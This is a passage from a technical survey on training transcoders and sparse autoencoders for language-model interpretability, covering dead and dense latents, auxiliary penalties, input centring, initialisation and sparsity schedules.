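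When the inputs have a large average, most of the rise in the pre-activation comes from changes to the encoder vector. Suppose the input has 4,096 dimensions, scaled as in Anthropic's recipe so that a typical entry is about 1 in size, and the average of each entry is about 0.1 away from zero. At each step, Adam moves each encoder weight by about the learning rate, and together these changes raise the pre-activation on an average input by about 0.08. The latent at −0.5 would then reach its threshold in about eight steps instead of 3,000.

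In a CLT without encoder biases, the penalty can act on silent latents only through the average input. If the code also centres the inputs, the average gradient for a latent that never fires is zero, so the penalty cannot systematically revive it. A CLT trained on centred inputs therefore needs encoder biases for the penalty to work.

The penalty also shortens the decoder vector. For a latent that never fires, no other loss counteracts this, and Adam could shrink a newly initialised decoder vector to almost nothing within about a hundred steps, much faster than the bias can rise when the inputs are centred. The penalty would then provide almost no gradient to revive the latent. Treating $\|d_i\|$ as a constant in this loss would prevent the shrinkage. Both the revival and the shrinkage may be slower in practice, because Anthropic's recipe clips the overall gradient to a norm of 1. Clipping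 could make the penalty's gradient so small that the small constant in Adam's denominator matters.

The penalty's main advantage over AuxK, besides reaching latents with negative pre-activations, is that it takes little computation. It needs only the pre-activations and the decoder vectors' lengths, with no second pass through the decoder. But it requires an encoder gradient for almost every latent on every token, which reduces the benefit of code that processes only active latents. JumpReLU already reduces this benefit somewhat because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, its approximate gradient is nonzero for some inactive latents.

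Lindsey and colleagues suggest either the penalty or AuxK for TopK dictionaries. TopK has no fixed threshold, so the penalty would need some other target, such as zero. The penalty could then raise latents whose pre-activations are always negative until AuxK can train them, which is a reason to try both. This is an inference from how the two losses work, not a published result.

### Alive without being useful

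Lindsey and colleagues warn that the penalty can give a false impression of improvement by keeping alive latents that contribute little to the computation. They give no data, but the balance described above shows how this could happen. At Anthropic's settings, a latent that never reduces the error would still fire about once in 11 million tokens. With a window of 10 million tokens, it would count as alive a little more than half the time.

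Such a latent also has few chances to become useful. In a run of 3 billion tokens, it would fire about 270 times, and its decoder vector would get a reconstruction gradient only on those tokens.

The same balance may explain why the penalty does not eliminate dead latents. As the sparsity coefficient rises during training, a useless latent has to fire less often for the two pushes to cancel, until it fires too rarely to appear in the window. In Draye and colleagues' GPT-2 CLT, which used the pre-activation penalty, the number of dead latents still grew as the sparsity penalty increased. Over the same run, L0 fell by about three orders of magnitude, and explained variance peaked early and then declined. Ordinary sparsity pressure would also produce this pattern, and without a run that omits the pre-activation penalty, we can't tell how many more latents would have died. The JumpReLU CLT from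 Zhuo and colleagues also used the penalty and has the same limitation.

Users report good results with Anthropic's recipe, but these don't show that the pre-activation penalty itself helps. Decode Research recommends enabling the penalty to match Anthropic's setup, and finds Anthropic's version of JumpReLU a bit easier to train than the original, which ideally needs 2 billion tokens or more. One of SAELens's developers had never got the original version to work on a toy model, and on real models often saw little fall in L0 during the first billion tokens. Anthropic's recipe worked in both settings, and changing the sparsity coefficient changed L0 as expected. However, these reports are about SAEs, and the recipe also changes the sparsity penalty, the gradient approximation, the bias initialisation and the sparsity warm-up, any of which could account for the improvement.

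A direct test would be to train two transcoders that differ only in whether they use the penalty, with both tuned to the same L0. If the penalised one has more live latents but the same FVU, the extra latents add little to reconstruction. A third transcoder would also be useful, trained without the penalty but with a dictionary large enough to give it as many live latents as the penalised one. If its FVU were lower than the penalised one's, that would mean the latents kept alive by the penalty contribute less to reconstruction than ordinary ones.

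The training code could record which latents fire again after being silent for a full window. Ablating these revived latents after training, by setting them to zero, would show how the error changes on the tokens where they fire. FVU averaged over all tokens is too insensitive for this. If 10,000 revived latents each fire once in 10 million tokens, at least one of them is active on only about one token in a thousand. Even if they removed all the error on those tokens, the average error would fall by only about 0.1%.

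A histogram of firing frequencies takes less compute than either test. If the penalty is keeping useless latents alive, many should cluster near the frequency at which the two pushes balance, and that cluster should move when $\lambda_P$ changes. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of each latent's firing frequency instead of the last step on which it fired, which would help reveal latents that are only just alive. But for a latent that fires once in 11 million tokens, the average would have to cover a very long stretch of training.

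None of these tests appears to have been published for a transcoder. The closest precedent is Google DeepMind's work on ghost gradients in SAEs, where keeping more latents alive did not give better dictionaries than resampling. That makes the objection plausible, but the result does not transfer directly because ghost gradients, unlike these penalties, train the decoder vector on the error.

The effect of useless latents depends on how often they fire. If 10,000 of them each fire once in 11 million tokens, a 100-token prompt has less than a 10% chance of activating even one, so they would rarely appear in attribution graphs. The reported dead rate would still be misleading, because it would make the dictionary's usable capacity look larger than it is. If the same latents each fired once in 330 tokens, they would add about 3,000 nodes to the prompt's unpruned graph.

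### Could the penalty create dense latents?

The penalty moves encoder vectors towards the average input, and Simon and colleagues found that SAE latents pointing strongly in that direction start out firing on every input. So the penalty could plausibly turn dead latents into dense ones. As an encoder vector's component along the average input grows, the latent's pre-activation rises on nearly all tokens at once, and momentum could make it overshoot from firing on none to firing on many.

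However, the penalty is far too weak to keep a latent dense. It acts only on tokens where the latent is silent, and where the latent fires, the sparsity penalty acts with a gradient about 11 million times as large. The latent would stay dense only if it reduced the error enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty. In a CLT without decoder biases, it might do so by supplying the constant part of the MLP output. Some latent has to supply that part anyway, so the pre-activation penalty might affect which latents become dense more than how many do.

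The version in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* carries a greater risk. These CLTs for image models use

$$\mathcal L_P = -\lambda_P\sum_i a_i, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-5},$$

which has neither a cut-off at the threshold nor a factor for the decoder's length. It continues to push up latents that already fire. Since these CLTs have no encoder biases, the loss averaged over all tokens is simply

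$$-\lambda_P\sum_i w_i\cdot\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average input. The loss falls whenever an encoder vector turns further towards $\mu$, including when the latent already fires on most tokens. The sparsity penalty offers little resistance at high activations, so only the reconstruction loss holds such a latent back.

No source seems to have measured whether either version of the penalty increases the number of dense latents. In CLTs trained with a penalty on dead latents, Harrasse and colleagues found latents that fire on 50–100% of the tokens in a particular language. But their interventions confirmed that these latents help determine the language of the model's output, so they may well have formed without the penalty. To isolate the penalty's effect, one would have to train the same transcoder with several values of $\lambda_P$, including zero, and compare the number of latents that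 fire on more than 10% of tokens at equal L0.

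## Initialisation and schedules that keep latents alive

AuxK and the pre-activation penalty act on latents that are already dead. How a run starts and how quickly it becomes sparse can keep many latents from dying. Centring the inputs has the strongest evidence, though all of it comes from SAEs. Most of the other measures are steps in published recipes and were not tested individually in that work.

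### Centring the inputs

A constant offset in the activations leaves many latents dead before training begins, and subtracting it removes this cause. Simon and colleagues did this by starting the SAE's shared bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. At initialisation, the share of dead latents fell from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. The two conditions differed only in the bias's starting value, and neither used an auxiliary loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of centring.

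The extra live latents were also useful. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. Centring helped JumpReLU SAEs too, for example by cutting dead latents from 62.8% to zero on the image model DINOv2-L. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, however, JumpReLU SAEs reached zero dead latents only with more than 640 latents active per input, ten times the target. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where the offset is small.

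In four of the 19 models, the arithmetic mean was a bad estimate of the centre because a few tokens with enormous activations pulled it far from most tokens. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens, is less affected by such outliers. Simon and colleagues computed it from only 500 tokens. For each model, the table gives the share of latents dead at initialisation in the layer where the choice of centre mattered most.

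| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Transcoder training can run into the same outliers. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation norm exceeds 20 times the batch average at some layer, and almost all of the discarded tokens are the first in their sequence. A mean computed before removing these tokens could be very inaccurate.

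An SAE can use one bias for both jobs because its input and output are the same vector. A transcoder needs two:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{out}} .$$

Here $b_{\text{in}}$ is the centre of the MLP's inputs and $b_{\text{out}}$ is the average of its outputs. A CLT needs one such pair per layer. It makes sense to keep $b_{\text{in}}$ fixed, since no term in the loss moves it towards the right value. After training, the encoder bias can absorb $b_{\text{in}}$ by becoming $b_{\text{enc}}-W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{in}}$, so the finished transcoder has no extra parameters.

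Instead of subtracting $b_{\text{in}}$ from the inputs, one could start each encoder bias at $-w_i\cdot b_{\text{in}}$. The pre-activations would be identical at first, but training would go differently. If an update changes $w_i$ by $\Delta$, the pre-activation of a latent with uncentred inputs shifts by $\Delta\cdot\mu$ on every token, where $\mu$ is the average input. When $\mu$ is large, even a small update can stop the latent from firing on any token. Subtracting $b_{\text{in}}$ from the inputs removes this shared shift throughout training.

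Existing recipes often correct for an offset in only the input or only the output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, initialise the output bias to the average MLP output so the latents don't have to reproduce it, but this does not correct an offset in the input. McDougall and colleagues subtract the decoder bias from the activations before encoding them. This is right for an SAE, but a transcoder's decoder bias is in the output space, and their paper gives no separate rule for transcoders.

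Normalising the input does not replace centring. Many transcoders read the MLP input after RMSNorm, which rescales each token but does not subtract an average over tokens. In the SAE experiments, rescaled LayerNorm left about 20% of latents dead on ESM3 and recovered fewer biological concepts than no preprocessing. For transcoders, the benefit of centring is inferred from the pre-activation formula. Counting dead latents at initialisation before and after centring would test it with little compute.

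### Whitening when centring is not enough

Centring leaves latents dead when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, as in Evo1. PCA whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and rescales each component to the same variance. It eliminated dead latents at initialisation in every model that Simon and colleagues tested. Rescaling each original coordinate separately left 49% of Evo1's latents dead, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank of the centred activations is below about 2% of their width. None of the language models they tested came close to that threshold.

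An SAE trained on whitened activations reconstructs the whitened vector, so its loss gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as one with a thousand times more. A transcoder can avoid this by whitening its input but not its target. The loss then still measures error in the real MLP output, and the encoder weights can absorb the whitening matrix after training. Low-variance input directions could still add noise to the pre-activations, so this needs testing before wide use.

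### Setting each bias from a firing rate

Anthropic's recipe sets the encoder biases from data so that every latent fires at the same rate to begin with. For a dictionary with $m$ latents, the target rate is $10{,}000/m$. With $m = 32{,}768$,

$$\frac{10{,}000}{32{,}768} \approx 30.5\% ,$$

so each latent starts out firing on almost a third of tokens, and about 10,000 fire on a typical token.

To find the bias, the training code runs a sample of tokens through the encoder and picks a constant for each latent. If $w_i\cdot x$ roughly follows a normal distribution with average $s_i$ and standard deviation $\tau_i$, and the threshold is $\theta$, that constant is

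$$b_i = \theta - s_i - 0.51\,\tau_i ,$$

because a normal variable lies more than 0.51 standard deviations above its average 30.5% of the time. Take a latent with $s_i = -0.3$, $\tau_i = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.1$. Without a bias, it would fire only on a token ten standard deviations above its average, so in practice never. A bias of 0.38 raises its average pre-activation to 0.08, and it fires on 30.5% of tokens.

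This cancels the mean offset, and with JumpReLU it also helps latents in low-variance directions, because the bias adapts to $\tau_i$. It wouldn't help those latents with TopK, because latents whose pre-activations vary more would still fill most of the $k$ places. The correction is made only at initialisation, so later updates to $w_i$ can bring the offset back unless the inputs are centred.

Below 10,000 latents, the rule gives an activation rate above 100%. For a CLT, the result depends on whether $m$ counts the latents in one layer or in all layers. With 36 layers of 32,768 latents, the rule gives 360,000 active latents per token if $m$ counts one layer, and 10,000, or 0.85% of the dictionary, if it counts all of them.

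Anthropic thinks this initialisation is important for avoiding dead latents, but does not report results without it. The SAE results on centring support the idea indirectly, but they don't show whether 10,000 is better than 1,000.

### Starting weights when input and target differ

Copying the decoder into the encoder gives an SAE latent a useful first response. With a unit vector $w$ as both encoder and decoder, a latent that fires writes $(w\cdot x)\,w$, which removes exactly the part of $x$ that lies along $w$. In a transcoder, the same latent changes the squared error by

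$$\|y-(w\cdot x)\,w\|^2-\|y\|^2 = (w\cdot x)^2-2\,(w\cdot x)(w\cdot y) .$$

Averaged over random directions $w$ in $n$ dimensions, this is $(\|x\|^2-2\,x\cdot y)/n$. In an SAE, $y = x$, so the average is always negative. In a transcoder, the latent helps on average only if $x\cdot y$ exceeds half of $\|x\|^2$. Copying is a better start than independent random vectors if the MLP's output tends to point the same way as its input, and a worse one if it tends to point the opposite way.

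Anthropic's recipe initialises the encoder differently depending on whether the input and target are the same. If they are, the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by $n/m$, which keeps the combined output from growing with the width of the dictionary. If they differ, it draws the encoder weights independently and uniformly between $-1/\sqrt m$ and $1/\sqrt m$.

Other groups still initialise a transcoder's encoder as the transpose of its decoder. McDougall and colleagues give this as the general rule for Gemma Scope 2, with decoder vectors of length 1 and the two matrices left untied during training. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image diffusion model, does the same. Kumar and colleagues use the transpose when the input and output have the same number of dimensions, though equal dimensions don't guarantee that it helps, and otherwise build an orthogonal set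 of decoder directions. These are examples of the method in use, and the evidence that it keeps latents alive comes from the SAEs of Gao and colleagues.

**Starting the decoder at zero** prevents latents from adding error at the start of training. Paulo and colleagues set both the decoder and the skip connection to zero, so their transcoder initially outputs the average MLP output for every token. The first update then moves each decoder vector towards the errors on the tokens where its latent fires, so the latent never writes in a random direction. This method doesn't work with every sparsity rule. Zhuo and colleagues rank latents by a score that scales with the length of the decoder vector, so every score would start at zero. Anthropic's sparsity and pre-activation penalties would also have no effect on the encoder at first.

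**The starting length of the encoder vectors** may also matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with two codebases. One starts every encoder vector at a length of about 0.58 regardless of the dictionary's width, while the other follows Anthropic's rule, which gives wider dictionaries shorter starting vectors. The table counts latents that fired at least once in about 200,000 tokens, a sample small enough to miss live latents that fire rarely.

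| Transcoder | Starting length | Live of 262k | Live of 524k | Live of 1M |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK, $K=64$, first codebase | fixed | 259k | – | 895k |
| TopK, $K=64$, second codebase | shrinks with width | 83k | 100k | 111k |
| JumpReLU, second codebase | shrinks with width | 202k | 263k | 262k |

Quadrupling the width of the second codebase's dictionaries added few live latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the shrinking starting length may be a reason. The two TopK rows show that the activation function is not the whole explanation, but the codebases also use different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting length. A JumpReLU run with the longer starting length still ended with some dead latents.

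Adam's step size may explain why a short starting length could leave more latents dead. With a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and 2,560 input dimensions, one full-sized Adam step can move an encoder vector by about 0.01. That is under 2% of the length of a vector that starts at 0.58, but more than a third of the length of one that starts at about 0.03, as vectors do under Anthropic's rule in a dictionary of a million latents. One bad update could turn such a short vector so far that the latent no longer activates on any input. This is an inference, which a run that changes only the starting length would test. Zhuo and colleagues also use a fixed starting length, and about 3% of the latents in their CLTs were dead at the end of training.

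Many of the latents behind the first codebase's high counts had barely moved from their random starting directions, so the counts do not show that training made good use of them all. In the 262k dictionary, the typical latent that did not match an MLP neuron kept a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its starting encoder vector. In the million-latent dictionary, only about 22,000 latents had a close match in a second run with a different random seed.

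**Starting from the MLP's own neurons** has the most direct evidence of any weight initialisation for transcoders. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies the responses of two vectors, called gate and up, and at high activations it responds roughly to their sum or their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder vector to one of these directions plus 10% noise, and start the decoder at zero. This reached the same loss sooner than their standard training and left fewer dead latents. The comparison changed the encoder's directions and zeroed the decoder together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

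The method also changes what the dictionary learns. The share of latents whose encoder vector resembles a neuron (cosine similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. Because about 262,000 latents are initialised from 20,480 neuron directions, about 13 latents start from each direction, separated only by noise. Some of the latents the method keeps alive may therefore be near-copies of one another. For anyone using a transcoder because single neurons are hard to interpret, these are drawbacks to weigh against the lower dead rate.

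### Building a CLT from single-layer models

A CLT can also start from dictionaries trained in earlier runs. McDougall and colleagues do this for the multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2, mainly because single-layer models take less compute to train and are easier to run in parallel.

Simply joining the single-layer dictionaries gave them many latents in different layers for more or less the same concept. They therefore select latents in order of depth:

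1. Start with the earliest layer and take latents from the front of its Matryoshka dictionary, beginning with the innermost of its nested groups.
2. For each chosen latent, find the most similar latent in each later dictionary, using the dot product of the early decoder vector with the later encoder vector.
3. Mark those later latents as taken.
4. Move to the next layer and choose only from latents that have no mark.

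The joined model starts with more active latents than the finished one should have. If each of the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B contributed 10 active latents per token, the CLT would start with an L0 of 260 summed over layers, while the released CLTs have target L0s of 50 or 150. McDougall and colleagues set the initial L0 target to the summed L0 of the chosen latents and lower it over 50,000 steps.

This should prevent deaths early in training, because each latent starts with an encoder that detects something and a decoder that reduces some error. Latents can still die later in training as L0 falls. Skipping near-duplicates also leaves gaps. A skipped latent at layer 9 used to help reconstruct that layer, so an earlier latent now has to learn to write there. Copying the skipped latent's decoder vector to the earlier latent might fill the gap, though the paper does not describe this step.

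McDougall and colleagues warm-started a crosscoder, a related multi-layer dictionary, from single-layer latents, and its decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training. They take this as a sign that the single-layer latents are good approximations to what the larger model needs. They do not report dead-latent counts with and without the warm start, so its effect on dead latents is unmeasured.

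### Reaching the target sparsity slowly

Several of the recipes above start with far more active latents than they end with and reduce the number gradually. Anthropic raises the sparsity coefficient linearly from zero over the whole run. McDougall and colleagues raise it over the first 50,000 steps. Zhuo and colleagues lower the TopK budget of their CLTs from 3,600 to 360 over the first 0.82 billion tokens, about a quarter of training, and then hold it constant.

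Allowing more active latents per token early in training gives each latent more chances to learn. In those CLTs, about 65% of the tokens on which the average latent is active come during that first quarter. A higher early limit also means that more latents are alive at the start. For a layer with 32,768 latents and a moderate mean offset ($\gamma = 3$), the formula for death by TopK gives about 9% of latents alive when 100 can be active per token, and about 2% when only 10 can.

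A linear schedule from $K$ = 3,600 to 360 shrinks $K$ proportionally faster towards the end. Halving it from 3,600 to 1,800 takes more than half of the schedule, but halving it from 720 to 360 takes only a ninth. Shabalin and Piotrowski lower $K$ from 256 to 32 along a power law, which typically falls fast early and slowly later. Nobody seems to have compared how the two shapes affect dead latents.

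Raising a penalty coefficient slowly does not guarantee that L0 falls slowly. In the Llama-3.2-1B CLT of Draye and colleagues, L0 was below 100 a third of the way through training, and it took the rest of the run to reach 22.5. The quadratic penalty in Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU run makes this worse. Its push on the number of active latents is

$$\frac{4\lambda}{L_0^{*}}\,(L_0-L_0^{*}),$$

where $L_0^{*}$ is the target of 360. They raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 over the same 0.82 billion tokens. But while 100,000 latents are active, a $\lambda$ of only 0.05 gives a push of about 55. Once 720 are active, the full $\lambda$ of 5 gives a push of 20. The pressure can therefore be strongest early, when most latents have not yet become useful. This may be part of the reason that 41.2% of latents in this run died despite the gradual ramp. Lowering the target along with L0, as McDougall and colleagues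 do for their multi-layer models, would keep the difference small and the push more even.

The direct evidence for increasing sparsity gradually in CLTs comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who saw latents die when L0 fell too fast while they were tuning their JumpReLU penalty. All of their TopK variants used the same annealing schedule, so the low dead rates of those variants cannot show how much the schedule contributed. Simon and colleagues caution that in SAEs, lowering $K$ can itself kill latents that were alive at the start. For example, a latent that ranks 2,000th on its best token fires when $K$ is 3,600 but stops firing once $K$ drops below 2,000, unless training has raised its rank by then.

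## Why some latents fire on most tokens

Measures that keep latents alive do not limit how often they fire, so a dictionary with no dead latents can still have many dense ones. Dense latents may be products of training, formed because the loss penalizes frequent firing only weakly or because a constant offset keeps some latents active. Or they may represent things the language model computes on most tokens. Most of the evidence comes from SAEs on the residual stream, and it suggests that both explanations are partly right.

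### What frequent firing costs

The latents' firing frequencies $f_i$ add up to L0, so the average L0 penalty per token is

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds $0.5\lambda$ to the average sparsity penalty per token, the same as fifty latents that each fire on 1%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument for JumpReLU SAEs and noted that a very similar one applies to TopK. The argument doesn't depend on what the dictionary reconstructs, so it also holds for transcoders and CLTs.

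A cheap penalty does not make a latent dense by itself, because firing also has to reduce the error. Suppose the error has a component $p$ along a latent's decoder vector, which has length 1. If the latent fires with an activation of $p$, the squared error falls by $p^2$ and the penalty rises by $\lambda$, so firing pays whenever $p$ exceeds $\sqrt\lambda$. If $p$ varies between tokens like a normal distribution with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the latent should fire with frequency

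$$f = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\sqrt\lambda}{s}\right).$$

A second latent with the opposite encoder and decoder vectors can cover the negative values of $p$. The table gives both frequencies, with $m$ and $s$ in units of $\sqrt\lambda$.

| Average $m$ | Spread $s$ | Latent fires on | Opposite latent fires on |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 3 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
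| 3 | 1 | 97.7% | 0.003% |

This simple model assumes that the encoder can read $p$ exactly and that other latents do not interfere. It predicts two kinds of dense latent. A signal that varies widely around zero gives a pair of opposite latents, each active on less than half of tokens. A signal with a large average gives a single latent that is almost always on.

The tanh penalty used for many CLTs is almost flat for large activations, much like an L0 penalty. With $c = 4$ and a decoder vector of length 1, the penalty is $0.96\lambda$ for an activation of 0.5 and $\lambda$ for an activation of 10, whereas an L1 penalty would be twenty times as large for the second activation as for the first. The tanh penalty's gradient is only $0.005\lambda$ at an activation of 1, so it does little to shrink the activations of a latent that already fires strongly.

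Fewer latents fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gated SAEs, an older design, than in JumpReLU or TopK SAEs. This is indirect evidence about the role of the penalty. In the discussion under *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, one of the developers suggests that Gated SAEs roughly approximate JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The developer guesses that switching JumpReLU SAEs to L1 would get rid of the dense latents, though the team had not checked this. Smith and colleagues also caution that Gated SAEs may split one dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

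### Offsets and missing biases

Simon and colleagues showed that the same constant offset leaves some SAE latents dead before training and makes others dense. By symmetry, their formula for the share of latents whose pre-activations are never positive also gives the share whose pre-activations are always positive.

However, an always-on latent, unlike a dead one, gets a gradient on every token, so training can make it more specific. Whether it does depends on how strongly the sparsity rule discourages firing, and both the tanh penalty and JumpReLU's approximate gradient are weak for latents that fire far above their thresholds. The offset is also small in the language models Simon and colleagues tested, so it may explain few dense latents in language-model transcoders.

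In CLTs without a decoder bias, some latents may also be dense because the latents have to write the average MLP output. Zhuo and colleagues train such CLTs with 360 active latents per token, which together explain about 73% of the variance in the MLP outputs, or about 0.2% each on average. If the average output made up 5% of the squared size of the outputs at every layer, one always-on latent that wrote it to all 36 layers would account for 5%, roughly 25 times as much as the average active latent. The 5% is only an illustration, but even a much smaller constant part would justify a dedicated latent.

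The claim that a CLT needs an always-on latent for this purpose is an inference from the equations, and it is uncertain for two reasons. First, these CLTs also have no encoder biases, so a latent can stay on steadily only if its inputs have a constant part that it can read. Second, TopK activates 360 latents on every token, so many ordinary latents could each write a little of the average output, making a dedicated latent unnecessary.

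SAEs provide some indirect support for this explanation. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. But those SAEs already have a bias that can supply the average output, so their dense latents may be adjusting the size of that component from token to token. If so, adding a decoder bias to a CLT would not remove every latent of this kind.

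### Removing the dense directions and training again

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (June 2025), by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, makes the main case that dense latents are real signals. They studied SAEs on the residual stream, mostly the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents each, and used the common density cut-off of firing on 10% of tokens.

Their central experiment tests whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations:

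1. Take an SAE trained on layer 25, the last layer of the model, and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Remove that subspace from the activations and train a new SAE on what remains.
3. As a control, remove the subspace of an equal number of latents that are not dense, and train a third SAE.

With the dense subspace removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If dense latents were accidents of training, new ones should have formed in other directions.

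This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the network uses it. In the simple model above, a latent becomes dense when activations along its direction have a large average or spread, so removing those directions would remove the dense latents whether or not later computation uses them. The control matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed. A stricter control would remove sparse directions that carry as much variance as the dense ones.

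Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents levels off within about 100,000 training steps. They take this as a sign of consistent structure in the residual stream. The plateau rules out noise from late in training, but latents that are dense from the start because of an offset could also produce it.

The share of dense latents is steady across the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two, so layer 25 is not typical. Transcoders for middle layers may have a different mix of dense latents.

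### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Most dense SAE latents have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j\ne i}\ \cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

which is close to 1 when some latent $j$ opposes it in both vectors. (Two identical latents would score 1 as well, but they found no such duplicates.) Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same pattern appears in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

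A signal that can be positive or negative should produce a pair of latents, since a single latent can only write in one direction. Gao and colleagues had suggested a different explanation a year earlier. In their GPT-2 SAEs, the less dense member of each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it cancels out spurious activations of the denser one, as a symptom of failed optimisation.

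The two accounts make different predictions about whether paired latents fire together, because one latent can cancel another only if both fire on the same token. According to the workshop paper, most dense latents never fire together with their opposite partner. This is evidence against cancellation, at least in the SAEs the paper studied. Anyone with a trained dictionary can run the same check by counting how often each pair fires together.

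The workshop paper also reports that the dense subspace stays much the same when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed, but the individual dense latents change. This makes sense because when several latents fire on most tokens, sparsity does little to favor one set of axes over another. Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may span the model's true dense directions without lining up with them. A label for one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary mixture of those directions, even if the subspace is real.

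In a transcoder, opposite pairs have a further use. With plain ReLU and no biases, a pair with encoder vectors $\pm w$ and decoder vectors $\pm d$ writes

$$\max(0,\,w\cdot x)\,d-\max(0,\,-w\cdot x)\,d = (w\cdot x)\,d ,$$

which is a linear function of the input. A transcoder without a skip connection could therefore use such pairs to copy the linear part of an MLP's behaviour. Those latents would be dense because the linear part acts on every token, even though neither stands for a particular concept. This follows from the equations, and a transcoder that shows it has yet to be published.

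### Kinds of dense latent, and which could appear in a transcoder

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six kinds using automated tests. The last column of the table is an inference about transcoders, which only have to reproduce an MLP layer's output, not the whole residual stream.

| Kind | What identifies it | Where it appears | In an MLP transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Tracks distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context | Sentence and paragraph types mostly before layer 10, context type throughout | Plausible |
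| Context-binding | Steering moves the text towards whatever the latent fired on earlier in the same context | Middle layers | Doubtful |
| Nullspace | Reads directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 | Plausible in late layers |
| Alphabet | Promotes or suppresses tokens with the same first letter | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 | Plausible in the last layers |
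| Meaningful-word | Fires on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers | Plausible |
| Principal component | Reconstructs the direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair in most layers | Depends on the MLP's output |

Nullspace and alphabet latents make up as much as 60% of dense latents at layer 25. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts.

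The evidence is strongest for latents that track position, because Gao and colleagues found them independently. In their SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the two densest latents always tracked position. One fired on about 40% of tokens and became more active as the context went on. The other fired on about 35% and was most active near the beginning. Another recurring latent responded to repetition and fired on about 20% of tokens.

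The best evidence that the model uses a dense direction comes from nullspace latents. Sun and colleagues removed the information along individual nullspace directions and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain of the next token. One latent affected entropy far more than a control group of 50 random latents did. The effect shrank when they froze the scaling factor of the final normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence through that step. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

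The claim about context-binding latents is more tentative. One latent in layer 12 seems to track facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along the directions of such latents and asked a language model whether the generated text resembled examples on which the latent had fired. The judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same context and in 53–80% when they came from other contexts. The latent could store the current topic, but the experiment does not rule out that it represents an abstract property that is hard to describe.

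Whether these kinds of dense latents also appear in transcoders depends on which part of the model writes the signal. An SAE at layer 15 has to reconstruct a position signal even if an earlier layer wrote it, because the signal is still in the residual stream. A per-layer transcoder needs a latent for that signal only at layers where the MLP itself writes position information. Context-binding latents seem less likely in transcoders because attention, rather than the MLP, moves information between tokens. Position and confidence latents seem more likely, since earlier work found individual neurons for both signals.

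A per-layer transcoder should therefore have fewer dense latents than a residual-stream SAE at the same layer, apart from any that copy linear behaviour. In a CLT, dense latents should be more common in early layers, where a single activation can reduce the error at many layers. Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK model is consistent with this, since it activates an average of 13.8 latents per token at layer 3 even though that layer is easy to reconstruct. They attribute this to the fact that writing to later layers uses little of the sparsity budget. However, that average could come from a few dense latents or from thousands of rare ones.

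### What transcoders show directly

Few studies measure dense latents in transcoders or CLTs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues publish no counts of dense latents for their transcoders and CLTs. McDougall and colleagues show frequency histograms only for residual-stream SAEs. They also describe training Gemma Scope 2 with an extra penalty on frequent firing, so its transcoders would not reliably show how many dense latents form without that penalty. The clearest direct observation is of the dense, language-specific latents that Harrasse and colleagues found in their CLTs.

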